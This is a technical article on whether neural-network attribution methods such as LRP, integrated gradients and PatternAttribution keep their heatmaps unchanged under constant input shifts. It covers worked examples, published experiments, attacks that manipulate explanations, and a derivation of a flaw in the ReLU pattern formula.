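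The zᴮ-rule uses the pixel values but can still pass the input invariance test. It needs the lowest and highest values that each pixel can take, lᵢ and hᵢ. It multiplies positive weights by xᵢ − lᵢ and negative weights by xᵢ − hᵢ, which compares the image with the permitted image that suppresses the neuron most. If the user shifts the bounds with the data, from 0 and 1 to −1 and 0, the differences stay the same, and so do the scores. The rule fails if the user doesn't shift the bounds. A shift that differs between pixels requires separate bounds for each pixel, which the formula allows.

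The earlier derivation also covers the ε-rule, although it isn't part of this family. Its denominator is the full pre-activation plus a small constant ε, so the change in a pixel's score is the same as under the z-rule but with a slightly larger denominator. A larger ε shrinks both the scores and the change in them.

For the example neuron and a shift of −1, the pixel scores are:

| Rule for the first layer | Network 1 | Network 2 |
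|---|---|---|
| z-rule, bias included | (1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| z-rule, bias left out | (0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| ε-rule with ε = 0.5 | (0.5, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) |
| αβ-rule with α = 1, β = 0, bias included | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0) |
| w²-rule | (0.4, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.1) |
| zᴮ-rule, bounds moved | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| zᴮ-rule, bounds left at 0 and 1 | (0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| zᴮ-rule, bounds moved, positive bias included | (0.5, 0) | (0.14, 0) |

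The αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0 matches the z⁺-rule when the inputs aren't negative. In network 2, both pixels make negative contributions, so all the relevance goes to the positive bias and the heatmap is blank. Negative pixel values are outside the z⁺-rule's intended range, but a shift of +1 keeps the pixel values positive and still changes the z⁺-rule's scores, to (0.375, 0.125).

The last row matters in practice. When Montavon and colleagues explained two large image classifiers, CaffeNet and GoogleNet, they couldn't require negative biases because others had already trained the networks. Instead, they added any positive bias to the denominators of the zᴮ- and z⁺-rules. This changes nothing in network 1, where the example neuron's bias is negative. In network 2 it adds 2.5 to a denominator of 1, and most of the relevance goes to the bias. The zᴮ-rule therefore passes the invariance test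 in its original form but not with this addition. One could repair it by adding the neuron's lowest pre-activation over all permitted pictures, when that is positive, instead of the bias, because this number is the same in both networks.

Although the w²-rule passes the constant-shift test, it ignores the pixel values when it divides a neuron's relevance, so the black pixel gets 0.1. On a task with pairs of handwritten digits, Montavon and colleagues found that the w²-rule's heatmaps were blurred and not perfectly aligned with the digits, while the zᴮ-rule's were also blurred but well aligned.

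### What LRP's authors recommend

In their tutorial, Montavon and colleagues recommend the zᴮ- or w²-rule for the first layer, depending on the type of input, and the z⁺-rule for hidden layers. The z-rule isn't among these defaults. Someone who follows this advice, shifts the bounds with the data and leaves out the biases will get the same heatmap for networks 1 and 2. The z⁺-rule introduces no difference between the networks because the values in their hidden layers don't change.

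In a footnote, Kindermans and colleagues equate LRP with the z-rule, and the only versions of deep Taylor decomposition they test are the z-rule and PatternAttribution. Their result therefore applies to LRP with the z-rule in the first layer and, by the derivation above, to LRP with the ε-rule there, which the tutorial mentions as successful for classifying texts. It doesn't apply to the rules recommended for the first layer in the tutorial, which dates from June 2017, five months before the criticism.

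The recommended combination has a weakness that a constant shift can't reveal. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes a network in which parts of the image have no connection to the output being explained. The paper adds a layer with two new neurons that receive signals from those parts and cancel each other out, so the network still computes the same function. The z⁺-rule counts only positive contributions, so it leaves out the cancelling neuron and sends almost all the relevance through the other one, to parts of the image that don't affect the output.

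The tutorial also recommends training networks with zero or negative biases, partly to match the deep Taylor derivation. But whether a first-layer bias meets this condition depends on the pixel scale. The example neuron meets it when black is 0 and violates it when black is −1, although its response to each picture is the same on both scales. For the zᴮ-rule, a better condition is that some permitted picture switches the neuron off, which is true in both cases.

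## How far can a shift distort a heatmap?

For gradient times input and the z-rule, a shift m changes the heatmap by m ⊙ ∂f/∂x. Someone who can choose m freely can therefore add almost any picture to a heatmap, except where the gradient is zero. Kindermans and colleagues showed this on MNIST with three shifts: a uniform −1, an image of a checkered box, and a hand-drawn cat.

### The experiments

Network 1 had three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons. The researchers trained it with stochastic gradient descent for 10 epochs (passes through the training images), and it reached 98.3% accuracy. The paper calls it a convolutional neural network but describes a multi-layer perceptron, in which each neuron receives input from every neuron in the layer below. The difference matters for the checkered box and the cat because these shifts vary across the image. In a perceptron, each first-layer neuron receives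 the whole image and has its own bias, which can cancel any shift. A convolutional layer uses the same weights and bias at every position, so the bias generally can't cancel a shift that varies.

For each shift, Kindermans and colleagues compared the two networks' heatmaps of a digit side by side. A method passed if the heatmaps looked identical. They also tested SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to each of many copies of an image and averages the heatmaps another method gives for them. The average often looks sharper than a single heatmap.

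| Method | Uniform −1 | Checkered box | Cat | Uniform −1, with SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | same | not tested | not tested | same |
| Guided Backprop | same | not tested | not tested | same |
| PatternNet | same | not tested | not tested | same |
| Gradient times input | changed | changed | changed | changed |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | changed | changed | changed | changed |
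| Integrated gradients, black baseline | same | changed | changed | same |
| LRP (z-rule) | changed | changed | changed | changed |
| PatternAttribution | same | same | same | same |

The paper doesn't specify which shift the SmoothGrad experiment used, but it was almost certainly the uniform one, because the black baseline passed the invariance test. That baseline sets every pixel to the darkest value in the dataset, so it shifts with the inputs when the same constant is added to every pixel, but not when the added shift is a picture.

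The missing results for the gradient and Guided Backprop don't matter much, since both methods must pass the input invariance test for any constant shift that the biases cancel. PatternNet's result would depend on whether its estimated patterns stay the same after the shift.

SmoothGrad can't repair a method that fails. If it uses the same noise for both networks, each noisy copy in network 2 is the corresponding copy in network 1 plus m. For gradient times input, the averaged heatmap therefore changes by

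m ⊙ (average gradient over the noisy copies)

The noise averages out, but m remains because it is the same in every copy. If the underlying method gives equal scores for every pair of copies, their averages are equal too. If the noise were drawn separately for each set of copies, the two averages would differ slightly even for a method that passes.

### Drawing a cat

To make the cat appear, Kindermans and colleagues picked one digit x and a heatmap s that they wanted it to receive. Write g for network 1's gradient at x. Network 2 has the same gradient at the shifted digit, so gradient times input gives it the scores (x + m) ⊙ g. Setting these equal to s and solving for m gives

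m = s / g − x

with the division done pixel by pixel.

The example neuron from earlier has the input (0.5, 0), the gradient (2, 1) and the scores (1, 0). Suppose we want the scores (0, 2), which give all the credit to the black pixel. The formula gives m = (0/2 − 0.5, 2/1 − 0) = (−0.5, 2). The shifted input is (0, 2), and the corrected bias is −1.5. The output is still 0.5, but the scores are now (0, 2).

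The formula requires very large pixel values where the gradient is small. If a pixel's gradient is 0.001 and the desired score is 1, its value has to be 1,000, on a scale where black and white are only 1 apart. If the gradient is exactly zero, the formula is undefined. The −x term also subtracts the digit from its own image.

Kindermans and colleagues therefore clipped every entry of m to between −0.3 and 0.3, which kept the digit visible. They note that the heatmap would show only the cat without clipping. For the example neuron, clipping changes m to (−0.3, 0.3) and the scores to (0.4, 0.3), a mixture of the original heatmap and the intended one.

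Clipping also limits the distortion under gradient times input. A fully white pixel with slope g originally scores g, and after the shift it scores between 0.7g and 1.3g. A black pixel with the same slope originally scores zero, and after the shift it scores between -0.3g and 0.3g. The digit's strokes therefore keep most of their relevance, and the cat shows up mainly on the black background, where the original scores were zero.

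By this measure, the uniform shift distorts the heatmap more. It changes each pixel's score by the full size of that pixel's gradient, over three times the largest change the clipped cat can cause. A reader may also be less likely to notice the distortion, because the shift adds the pattern of the gradient instead of a recognisable drawing.

The cat shift is tailored to one digit, but the preprocessing adds it to all of them. Another digit generally has a different gradient, so the cat in its heatmap is distorted, with the opposite sign wherever the two gradients have opposite signs.

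An attacker would need the network's gradient and control over both the preprocessing and the first-layer biases. Someone who can only submit images can't do this, because adding the cat without correcting the biases would generally change the output. The most plausible attacker is a developer who hands a finished model and its preprocessing to an auditor. Kindermans and colleagues expect that a person would notice a cat in an image heatmap, but they doubt that anyone would catch a similar manipulation of an audio or language model. The uniform shift can occur without an attacker if the pixels are on a different scale.

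### How good is the evidence?

The paper reports no numerical distance between heatmaps, and it tests shifts on only one small network and one dataset. It also includes VGG-16 heatmaps for photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, but these compare reference points and involve no shift.

For most of the methods this is a minor weakness. The algebra already shows that, in any ReLU network whose first-layer biases can cancel the shift, the gradient passes the invariance test and gradient times input and the z-rule fail it. The pictures only show how bad the failure looks. They are weaker evidence about PatternAttribution, because its reference point is estimated from data and two heatmaps can look identical without being equal.

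There seems to be no published replication with numerical scores. Quantus, a software library for evaluating explanations, includes the test, but its version supports only uniform shifts (−1 by default) and returns "True" if the scores stay the same. It therefore can't run the checkered-box or cat experiment, or tell a slight change from a severe one. A graded score could divide the length of the change in the heatmap by the length of the original heatmap. For the example neuron and a shift of −1, the z-rule's scores change from (1, 0) by (−2, −1), which gives a ratio of about 2.2.

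Two studies described earlier found related failures, but neither replicates the constant-shift result. *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps* studied the effect of multiplying by the input. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* tested implementation invariance on VGG-19, which is much larger than the MNIST network.

### Changing the image instead of the network

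Later researchers found ways to change heatmaps without touching the biases. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, altered individual images so slightly that a person would hardly see the difference. Their algorithm looks for an altered image x′ that minimises

‖h(x′) − hᵗ‖² + γ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²

Here h(x′) is the heatmap of the altered image, hᵗ is the heatmap the attacker wants, and γ sets how strongly the algorithm penalises changes in the network's output f. The search is guided by how the heatmap responds to changes in the image. A ReLU network's gradient is constant except at sudden jumps, so it can't provide that guidance. The search therefore used softplus, a smooth approximation, in place of the ReLUs, and the resulting image was tested on the original network.

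They applied this to VGG-16 with 100 randomly selected ImageNet images for each of six methods. The target was the heatmap of another image, so a picture of a dog could receive the heatmap of a cat. For every method, the altered images' heatmaps closely resembled the targets. All the classifications stayed the same, and the outputs typically changed by about 0.001. They report comparable results for three other networks.

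The six methods included the gradient, Guided Backprop and PatternAttribution, all of which passed the constant-shift test. The version of LRP used the zᴮ-rule in the first layer and the z⁺-rule above it. This combination also passes if the user shifts the pixel bounds with the data. Passing the constant-shift test therefore does not protect a method against this attack.

The attack is more powerful than the cat shift because it works on the original network, but it is less clear evidence of an error in the heatmaps. Networks 1 and 2 have the same slopes, whereas the network's slopes do change at an image altered by the attack, so a gradient heatmap that changes with them is still accurate. Dombrowski and colleagues trace the problem to the network itself, whose output can stay almost constant along a surface of similar images while the direction of its gradient changes sharply.

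They prove a limit on this turning for networks with softplus units, (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz)). As the image moves along a surface of equal output, the direction of the gradient can change by at most

β × C × distance along the surface

where C depends on the network's weights. A large β makes softplus almost a ReLU, while a small one smooths out its kink and tightens the bound. Computing the heatmap with β around 1 largely restored the original explanation in their experiments. SmoothGrad had a similar effect, though it takes many passes through the network instead of one. Averaging helps here because the attack exploits sharp local changes in the gradient, whereas a constant shift affects every noisy copy equally. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed method directly, but both methods were much harder to manipulate than the unsmoothed ones.

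### Retraining the network to mislead

In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) changed the network's weights rather than the images. In their example, a developer has an income-prediction model that relies on race. Instead of fixing the model, the developer retrains it so that a regulator can't see this in the heatmap. The retraining objective combines the usual classification loss with a penalty that is smallest when the heatmaps look the way the developer wants.

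Researchers trained VGG-19 so that LRP would highlight the border of every image. By their own threshold, this succeeded for 87.5% of 10,000 validation images, and the accuracy of the network's top guess fell only from 72.4% to 71.8%. They also tried to swap the heatmaps for "African elephant" and "firetruck" in images containing both. With LRP, this worked about 95% of the time on VGG-19, about a third of the time on ResNet-50, and never on DenseNet-121.

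Retraining could have changed what the network relies on, in which case the new heatmaps might be right. Heo and colleagues tested this on a DenseNet-121 retrained to mislead Grad-CAM, a method that highlights coarse regions of the image. They changed pixels in order of the importance a heatmap assigned them and measured how quickly the prediction deteriorated. The original heatmap identified the important pixels about equally well in the original and retrained networks, while the misleading heatmap did worse than a random order. This suggests that the retrained network still relied on similar parts of the image and the new heatmap was wrong, which makes this case closer to the constant-shift failure than the altered images are.

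*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) explains why such retraining is possible. Real images fill only a small part of the space of all possible pixel values. A network's outputs on that part don't determine its slopes in directions that lead away from it, so a developer can choose those slopes freely. For example, the corner pixels in MNIST are black in every image, and black is 0 on the scale from 0 to 1. Changing the weights on those pixels therefore doesn't affect the network's output on any image in the dataset, but it can change the gradients for those pixels.

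### Recent work

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, lists this vulnerability among the field's established results. Its claim that the change in a heatmap can be made arbitrarily large is too strong for the plain gradient, since a fixed ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces and therefore finitely many gradients. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) tests robustness with a targeted attack on 100 pairs of ImageNet images. It reports that its own method, SRD, resisted the attack better than five others, including integrated gradients and the z⁺-rule.

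Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, extended the attacks to CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. They altered a limited number of pixels to redirect heatmaps that show how well each patch of an image matches a phrase, while changing the models' probabilities by at most 0.004. The overlap between the most highlighted patches before and after the attack (shared patches divided by all patches in either set) was 0.45 to 0.55 on ImageNet and 0.73 to 0.87 on the Flickr30k photographs. An overlap of 0.5 means that two-thirds of the top patches stayed the same, so the average effect was smaller than the paper's striking examples suggest.

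Defences remain incomplete. Adversarial training trains a network on images altered to mislead it. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) found that this usually makes heatmaps sparser and more stable under changes to the input, but can make them less stable when the prediction stays the same. Smoothing the network's internal feature maps during training improved stability and kept most of the benefits of adversarial training.

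## Why does a reference point learned from data withstand the shift, and does it always?

PatternAttribution gave networks 1 and 2 the same heatmaps under all three MNIST shifts, including the cat image. Like the other deep Taylor rules, it passes the test if a constant shift leaves its search direction unchanged. That direction is the pattern, which the method estimates from data. For a linear neuron, the estimate is a covariance, which doesn't change when a constant is added to the inputs. For ReLU neurons, the published formula is slightly different, and a shift generally changes the estimate.

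### Signal and distractor

In *Learning how to explain neural networks*, Kindermans and colleagues introduce the idea with artificial data that have only two inputs. Each example contains a quantity y, drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, which the neuron should report. It also contains a disturbance e, drawn from a normal distribution, which adds the same amount to both inputs:

x = (y + e, e)

The signal is the part of the input that varies with y, here (y, 0). The distractor is the rest, (e, e). A neuron can recover y by subtracting the second input from the first, so its weights are w = (1, −1) and its bias is zero:

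w·x = (y + e) − e = y

If y = 0.5 and e = 2, the input is (2.5, 2) and the neuron outputs 0.5. The signal is (0.5, 0) and the distractor is (2, 2). The second input contains no information about y, but its weight is as large in magnitude as the first input's because the neuron subtracts it to cancel e.

The direction of the weights depends on the distractor. If e reached the second input at double strength, so that x = (y + e, 2e), the weights would have to be (1, −0.5). A heatmap of the weights would therefore change even though the signal stayed the same.

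*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives the same example in earlier work on brain imaging. One sensor records brain activity plus a heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second sensor's signal from the first's. Someone who read its weights as a map of the brain would conclude that both sensors pick up the activity of interest, and a surgeon who relied on that map could cut in the wrong place.

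An uninformative sensor can even get a larger weight than an informative one. In another of their examples, the first sensor averages 1.5 in one condition and −1.5 in the other, while the second sensor's average is the same in both. But the noise in the two sensors is correlated, so the second helps remove noise from the first. The best linear classifier gives the second sensor twice the weight of the first. The classifier's output has a correlation of 0.92 with the condition, compared with 0.83 for the first sensor alone.

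Haufe and colleagues therefore distinguish filters, which are sets of weights that extract a quantity from the data, from patterns, which describe how that quantity shows up in the data. They prove that each linear filter has exactly one corresponding pattern if the part of the data that the pattern leaves unexplained is uncorrelated with the extracted quantity. For a filter with a single output, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between the data and that output.

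### From the pattern to the scores

For a linear neuron, the pattern is

a = cov[x, y] / var(y)

Here y is the neuron's weighted sum w·x, and cov[x, y] has one entry per input, E[xᵢy] − E[xᵢ]E[y], where E is the average over the data. Each entry of a is a regression slope, the average change in that input when y rises by 1. In the toy data, the first input's covariance with y equals the variance of y, 1/3, and the second input's covariance is zero because e is unrelated to y. The pattern is therefore (1, 0), the direction of the signal.

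PatternAttribution uses the pattern to construct its reference point:

x₀ = x − a(w·x)

For the input (2.5, 2), the reference point is (2.5, 2) − 0.5 × (1, 0) = (2, 2), which is the distractor. The method compares the input with the same input after the signal has been removed. Every image and every neuron has its own reference point. Each reference point is a valid root because w·a is always 1, so w·x₀ = 0.

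If we put this reference point into the deep Taylor rule, the input cancels:

w ⊙ (x − x₀) / (w·x) × r = w ⊙ a(w·x) / (w·x) × r = w ⊙ a × r

The image still affects the scores because it determines the neuron's relevance r and which neurons are active. But the pixel values no longer appear in the last step, which assigns relevance to the pixels and is where the z-rule fails.

The toy neuron shows the difference. A shift of (1, 1) needs no change in its bias, because w·m = 0.

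| Search direction | Scores for (2.5, 2) | Scores after the shift, for (3.5, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Input (z-rule) | (2.5, −2) | (3.5, −3) |
| Weights (w²-rule) | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| Pattern (PatternAttribution) | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |

The w²-rule also passes, but it gives half the credit to an input that contains no signal.

In a deep network, PatternAttribution repeats this step at every layer. It follows the gradient calculation but multiplies each weight by the matching entry of the pattern. PatternNet instead replaces each weight with the pattern entry, so it estimates the signal rather than dividing the output among the inputs.

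### Why covariance ignores the shift

Adding m to every input changes both terms of the covariance by the same amount:

E[(x + m)y] − E[x + m]E[y] = E[xy] + mE[y] − E[x]E[y] − mE[y] = cov[x, y]

If y includes the bias, it is the same in both networks. If y leaves the bias out, it rises by the constant w·m, which doesn't change the covariance either. Networks 1 and 2 therefore have the same linear pattern. Their weights and the relevance of each first-layer neuron are also the same, so their pixel scores are equal. This holds exactly for any shift that the biases cancel, whether it is uniform or a picture of a cat.

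PatternAttribution's reference point moves with the data automatically. If we treat the bias as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1, that input has zero covariance with y, so the bias receives no relevance. The reference point is then x − az in network 1, where z is the full pre-activation, and x + m − az in network 2. The second is the first plus m, as a consistent change of coordinates requires.

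The linear version also gives the same attribution under a rescaling that changes the plain gradient. Multiplying one pixel by 10 and dividing its weight by 10 makes both the pixel's covariance with y and its pattern entry ten times larger, so the product of weight and pattern stays the same.

### The formula for ReLU neurons

Inputs that activate a ReLU neuron may vary with y in a different way from inputs that don't. Kindermans and colleagues therefore estimate one pattern for each group. PatternAttribution needs only the pattern for activating inputs, a₊, because inactive neurons receive no relevance. The published formula is

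a₊ = (E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y]) / (w·(E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y]))

where E₊ averages only over the inputs that activate the neuron.

The numerator resembles a covariance, but it isn't one, because it combines averages over two different groups. The average of y runs over all inputs, while the other averages run only over the activating ones. The covariance among activating inputs would contain E₊[y] instead of E[y]. As a result, a shift adds

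m(E₊[y] − E[y])

to the numerator. For a neuron that some inputs activate and others don't, E₊[y] is always larger than E[y], since the activating inputs are the ones with high y. The extra term disappears only for a neuron that every input activates.

The toy data make this concrete. Suppose e has a mean of zero. Over all examples, y averages 0. Over the activating examples, where y lies between 0 and 1, y averages 1/2 and y² averages 1/3. A shift of (1, 1) then has the following effect:

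| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| E₊[xy] | (1/3, 0) | (5/6, 1/2) |
| E₊[x]E[y] | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| a₊ as published | (1, 0) | (2.5, 1.5) |
| w ⊙ a₊ | (1, 0) | (2.5, −1.5) |
| a₊ with E₊[y] in place of E[y] | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The shift changes the neuron's scores but not its weights, bias or outputs. In the example with y = 0.5 and e = 2, the scores change from (0.5, 0) to (1.25, −0.75). The second input, which contains no signal, now counts as evidence against the output.

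In the paper that proposed input invariance, Kindermans and colleagues call PatternAttribution "by construction input invariant" because the covariance compensates for the shift. That argument is correct for the linear pattern but not for the ReLU formula on the same page.

### Where the formula comes from

Kindermans and colleagues start by splitting the covariance into two parts, which is correct. Call the numerator of the published formula C₊, and let C₋ be the same expression with the averages of xy and x taken over the inputs that don't activate the neuron. If π₊ is the share of inputs that activate it, then

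cov[x, y] = π₊C₊ + (1 − π₊)C₋

A shift changes both parts, but the changes cancel. In the toy data, half the inputs activate the neuron, so the shift of (1, 1) adds (0.25, 0.25) to the first part and −(0.25, 0.25) to the second. The published formula for a₊ keeps only the first part, so the changes no longer cancel.

The derivation then assumes that the signal accounts for each part separately. For the total covariance, it is enough that the distractor is uncorrelated with y. For the first part alone, the distractor d must satisfy

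E₊[dy] − E₊[d]E[y] = 0

If the distractor is independent of y and has mean μ, the left side equals μ(E₊[y] − E[y]). For a neuron that is sometimes inactive, this is zero only if μ is zero.

The problem can therefore arise even if no one shifts the data. Kindermans and colleagues define e in their toy data as a normal variable with any mean μ, and a mean of 1 has the same effect as the shift of (1, 1). They state that the ReLU formula solves the toy example, but it does so only when μ is zero. Haufe and colleagues assume that all variables have zero mean, and note that this loses no generality. That is true for a full covariance, but the ReLU formula's result depends on whether the means are zero.

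Another way to see the problem is to rewrite the numerator as

cov₊[x, y] + E₊[x](E₊[y] − E[y])

where cov₊ is the covariance among activating inputs. The published pattern is thus a mixture of how the activating inputs vary with y and what they look like on average. The average depends on how the programmer stored the pixels. In the toy data after the shift, it supplies 90% of the numerator's first entry and all of its second.

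### How far the pattern can move

Write δ for E₊[y] − E[y], and D for the denominator of the published formula before the shift. The shift changes a₊ by

δ(m − (w·m)a₊) / (D + (w·m)δ)

The bracket in the numerator removes the part of m that lies along the pattern, much as x₀ removes the signal from an input, so only the remaining part, which looks like distractor, matters. In the toy data, for example, adding a positive constant to the first input alone leaves a₊ at (1, 0).

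If we add 1 to the second input alone, the bias has to rise by 1 to compensate, and a₊ becomes (−2, −3). The scores per unit of output are now (−2, 3), so the input that contains the whole signal appears to reduce the output. With a shift of (0, 2/3), the denominator is zero and the pattern is undefined. For very large shifts that change w·x, the pattern approaches m / (w·m), a scaled copy of the shift, so if the shift were an image, the first-layer patterns would come to resemble it.

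Checking completeness doesn't expose the error, because the scores add up to the output both before and after the shift. This happens because the formula for a₊ divides by w times its own numerator, so w·a₊ equals 1 whenever the pattern is defined. In the toy example, the scores 1.25 and −0.75 still sum to 0.5.

The quality measure that Kindermans and colleagues propose for signal estimates would reveal it. Kleinicke (2018), in *Seminar elaboration of Learning how to explain neural networks*, gives the measure as

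ρ = 1 − max corr(v·(x − S(x)), y)

where S(x) is the estimated signal and the maximum runs over all vectors v. If the estimate is good, nothing in the remainder x − S(x) is correlated with y, and ρ is 1. With the pattern (1, 0), the remainder of the shifted toy data is (e + 1, e + 1), which has no correlation with y. With (2.5, 1.5), both entries are e + 1 − 1.5y. If e has a standard deviation of 1, their correlation with y among activating inputs is about −0.4, and ρ falls to 0.6.

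### What the software computes

The pattern-estimation code in signxai, a Python package for explaining neural networks, follows the paper's printed formula. The code, which comes from the older iNNvestigate library, averages x and xy over the inputs that activate the neuron, and averages y over all inputs. It then subtracts the product of the x and y averages from the xy average and stores the result as cov_xy.

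The code leaves the bias out when it calculates y, but uses the neuron's real activation, with the bias, to decide which inputs count as active. Leaving out the bias doesn't change the numerator, because a constant added to y cancels. The code includes a check on w·a, which its developers have switched off. The check would not have caught the problem, since w·a is 1 even for a distorted pattern.

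The package also offers a linear pattern, for which the code treats every input as active. All the averages then run over the same inputs, so the result is an ordinary covariance. Estimating patterns from shifted data therefore gives the same first-layer patterns as before with the linear option, but generally different ones with the ReLU option. Above the first layer, the patterns stay the same with either option because those layers receive the same values in networks 1 and 2.

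No published work seems to discuss how a shift affects the ReLU formula. Kleinicke's student seminar report from Heidelberg comes closest. He derives the pattern from the covariance among activating inputs, which gives E₊[y] where the paper has E[y]. He argues that the paper should have derived it this way because it is easier to follow, and he treats the two formulas as equivalent. He doesn't mention shifts, but only his formula is invariant to them.

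### What this means for the MNIST result

The calculation doesn't show that the MNIST experiment was wrong. Kindermans and colleagues don't say whether they estimated new patterns from the shifted digits. If they used network 1's patterns for both networks, the two heatmaps had to be identical, because w, a₊ and r were all the same. Their explanation of why PatternNet passes suggests that they did reuse the patterns. They group it with the gradient and Guided Backprop as a method that depends only on the network's weights or the pattern, and conclude that it will pass as long as the networks have identical weights.

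Reusing patterns would also have been normal practice. According to Kleinicke, estimating patterns for a large ImageNet classifier took three to four hours on four graphics processors, and needs repeating only when the network or the training data change. *PatternNet and PatternLRP*, notebook.community's guide to the nn_patterns software, also separates computing patterns from applying the methods. One notebook shows how to compute patterns for the small CIFAR-10 images, and another applies the methods to ImageNet after downloading a gigabyte of parameters.

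If the patterns were reused, the experiment provides little evidence about whether estimating them from data compensates for a shift, because any fixed numbers used in their place, even random ones, would also pass.

The heatmaps would also have matched if the researchers had subtracted each pixel's mean before estimating the patterns, since this removes the shift. They could also have used linear patterns, or code that differs from the printed formula. They compared the heatmaps by eye, so they might have missed a small difference.

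The corner pixels of the digit images can help distinguish some of these possibilities. A corner pixel that is black in every image always has the value 0 in network 1, so its pattern entry and its score are zero. In network 2, after the uniform shift, the pixel is always −1. Its true covariance would still be zero, because the pixel never varies, but the published formula gives its pattern entry a numerator of −δ. The pixel's weights are also unlikely to be zero, because training leaves them at their random starting values when the pixel is always 0. If someone re-estimated the patterns with the published formula, the second heatmap should contain noise in corners where the first is blank.

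### Repairing the formula

The simplest repair is Kleinicke's version, which replaces E[y] with E₊[y]. In the iNNvestigate-derived code, this means averaging y over the activating inputs, as the code already does for x and xy. The numerator is then a covariance within the activating inputs, so the earlier proof applies.

The other option is to measure x and y from their overall means:

E₊[(x − E[x])(y − E[y])]

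This is also unaffected by constants and stays closer to the original derivation. Its π₊-weighted value and the matching term for non-activating inputs still add up to the total covariance, but now a shift leaves each part unchanged. To get this result from the existing code, a user would have to subtract the mean image from the data and correct the first-layer biases, as in the construction of network 2. Otherwise the code would select the wrong activating inputs for each neuron.

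Both repairs return (1, 0) for the toy data, but they can give different scores for other data. If a pixel is white whenever the neuron is active and black whenever it is inactive, the first repair gives it a score of zero, because the pixel never varies among activating inputs. The second gives it a non-zero score if its weight isn't zero, because the pixel differs between activating inputs and the rest. Both repairs pass the constant-shift test, so it can't be used to choose between them.

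A user who wants invariance without changing the code can choose linear patterns, but these were worse than the ReLU version at identifying the important parts of ImageNet photographs.

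## Which other reference points pass, and is zero ever the right one?

PatternAttribution passes the constant-shift test, at least when its pattern is a true covariance, because its reference point moves with the data. Simpler reference points can also move with the data, and some require only an average of the training images.

### The reference has to move with the data

Integrated gradients gives the same scores for networks 1 and 2 if the baseline moves with the data, from x₀ to x₀ + m. The same proof covers any method that uses only the difference x − x₀ and the network's gradients at points between x₀ and x, because both are then equal in the two networks.

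In a linear model, moving the reference by m is also necessary for every pixel with a non-zero weight. Pixel i's score is wᵢ(xᵢ − x₀ᵢ), so if the reference moves by dᵢ less than the input does, the score changes by dᵢwᵢ.

Usually some rule picks the reference from the dataset. If r(X) is the reference that the rule computes from dataset X, the method passes whenever

r(X + m) = r(X) + m

A rule that always returns zero satisfies this equation only when the shift m is 0. The mean of each pixel over the dataset satisfies it for every m, because adding a constant to every value of a pixel adds the same constant to its mean.

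The black image that Kindermans and colleagues used with integrated gradients passes with a uniform shift but fails with a checkered box, because a single minimum for the whole dataset can't match a shift that varies between pixels. Taking the minimum separately for each pixel would fix this. On MNIST, that gives the same black image before any shift, since every pixel is black in some digit, and it would also have passed with the checkered box and the cat.

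The example neuron has weights (2, 1), bias −0.5 and input (0.5, 0). Suppose its dataset consists of one black and one white image, and let a shift of (0, 1), which changes only the second pixel, stand in for the checkered box. Integrated gradients then gives these scores:

| Baseline | No shift | Shift (−1, −1) | Shift (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0.5, 0) | (−1, −1) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| Lowest value in the dataset | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) |
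| Lowest value of each pixel | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| Mean of each pixel | (0, −0.5) | (0, −0.5) | (0, −0.5) |
| Average over both images | (−0.25, −0.5) | (−0.25, −0.5) | (−0.25, −0.5) |

In the last column, the lowest value in the dataset is still 0, but black is now stored as 1 in the second pixel. The baseline's second pixel is therefore darker than black, and the black pixel in the image gets half the credit because it is brighter than the baseline's.

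The last row is an example of expected gradients, which runs integrated gradients from many training images and averages the results. Each training image shifts with the data, so the average passes for every shift, provided the method draws the same images before and after. Its scores can differ from those of integrated gradients with the mean image as the baseline. Here the grey pixel equals the mean, so it scores zero with the mean baseline but −0.25 when the results are averaged over both images.

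The same condition applies to DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues developed as an alternative to gradient times input. DeepLIFT runs both the image and the reference through the network and records how much each neuron's value differs between them. It then passes the difference in output back through the layers, replacing the slope used by the gradient with the ratio of each neuron's change in output to its change in pre-activation. If the reference moves by m, every neuron has the same two values in both networks, so all the differences and ratios are the same. If the reference stays at zero, DeepLIFT fails. For a single ReLU neuron, the ratio equals the average slope along the path from the reference to the image, so the scores match those in the first row of the table. Kindermans and colleagues didn't test DeepLIFT.

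### Subtracting the mean first

The z-rule and gradient times input always use zero as their reference point, but a user can change which input zero represents. Kindermans and colleagues point out that many of the failing methods would pass if the user first normalised the data in a way that undoes the shift. They don't consider this a systematic solution, because the normalisation wouldn't undo other transformations.

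For a constant shift, the remedy is to subtract each pixel's mean μ from the images and correct the first-layer biases to match. In network 2, the mean is μ + m, so the centred images are the same as in network 1. The corrected biases are the same too:

b₂ + w·(μ + m) = b₁ − w·m + w·μ + w·m = b₁ + w·μ

The two networks have become one network with one set of inputs, and any method without randomness must give them the same heatmap.

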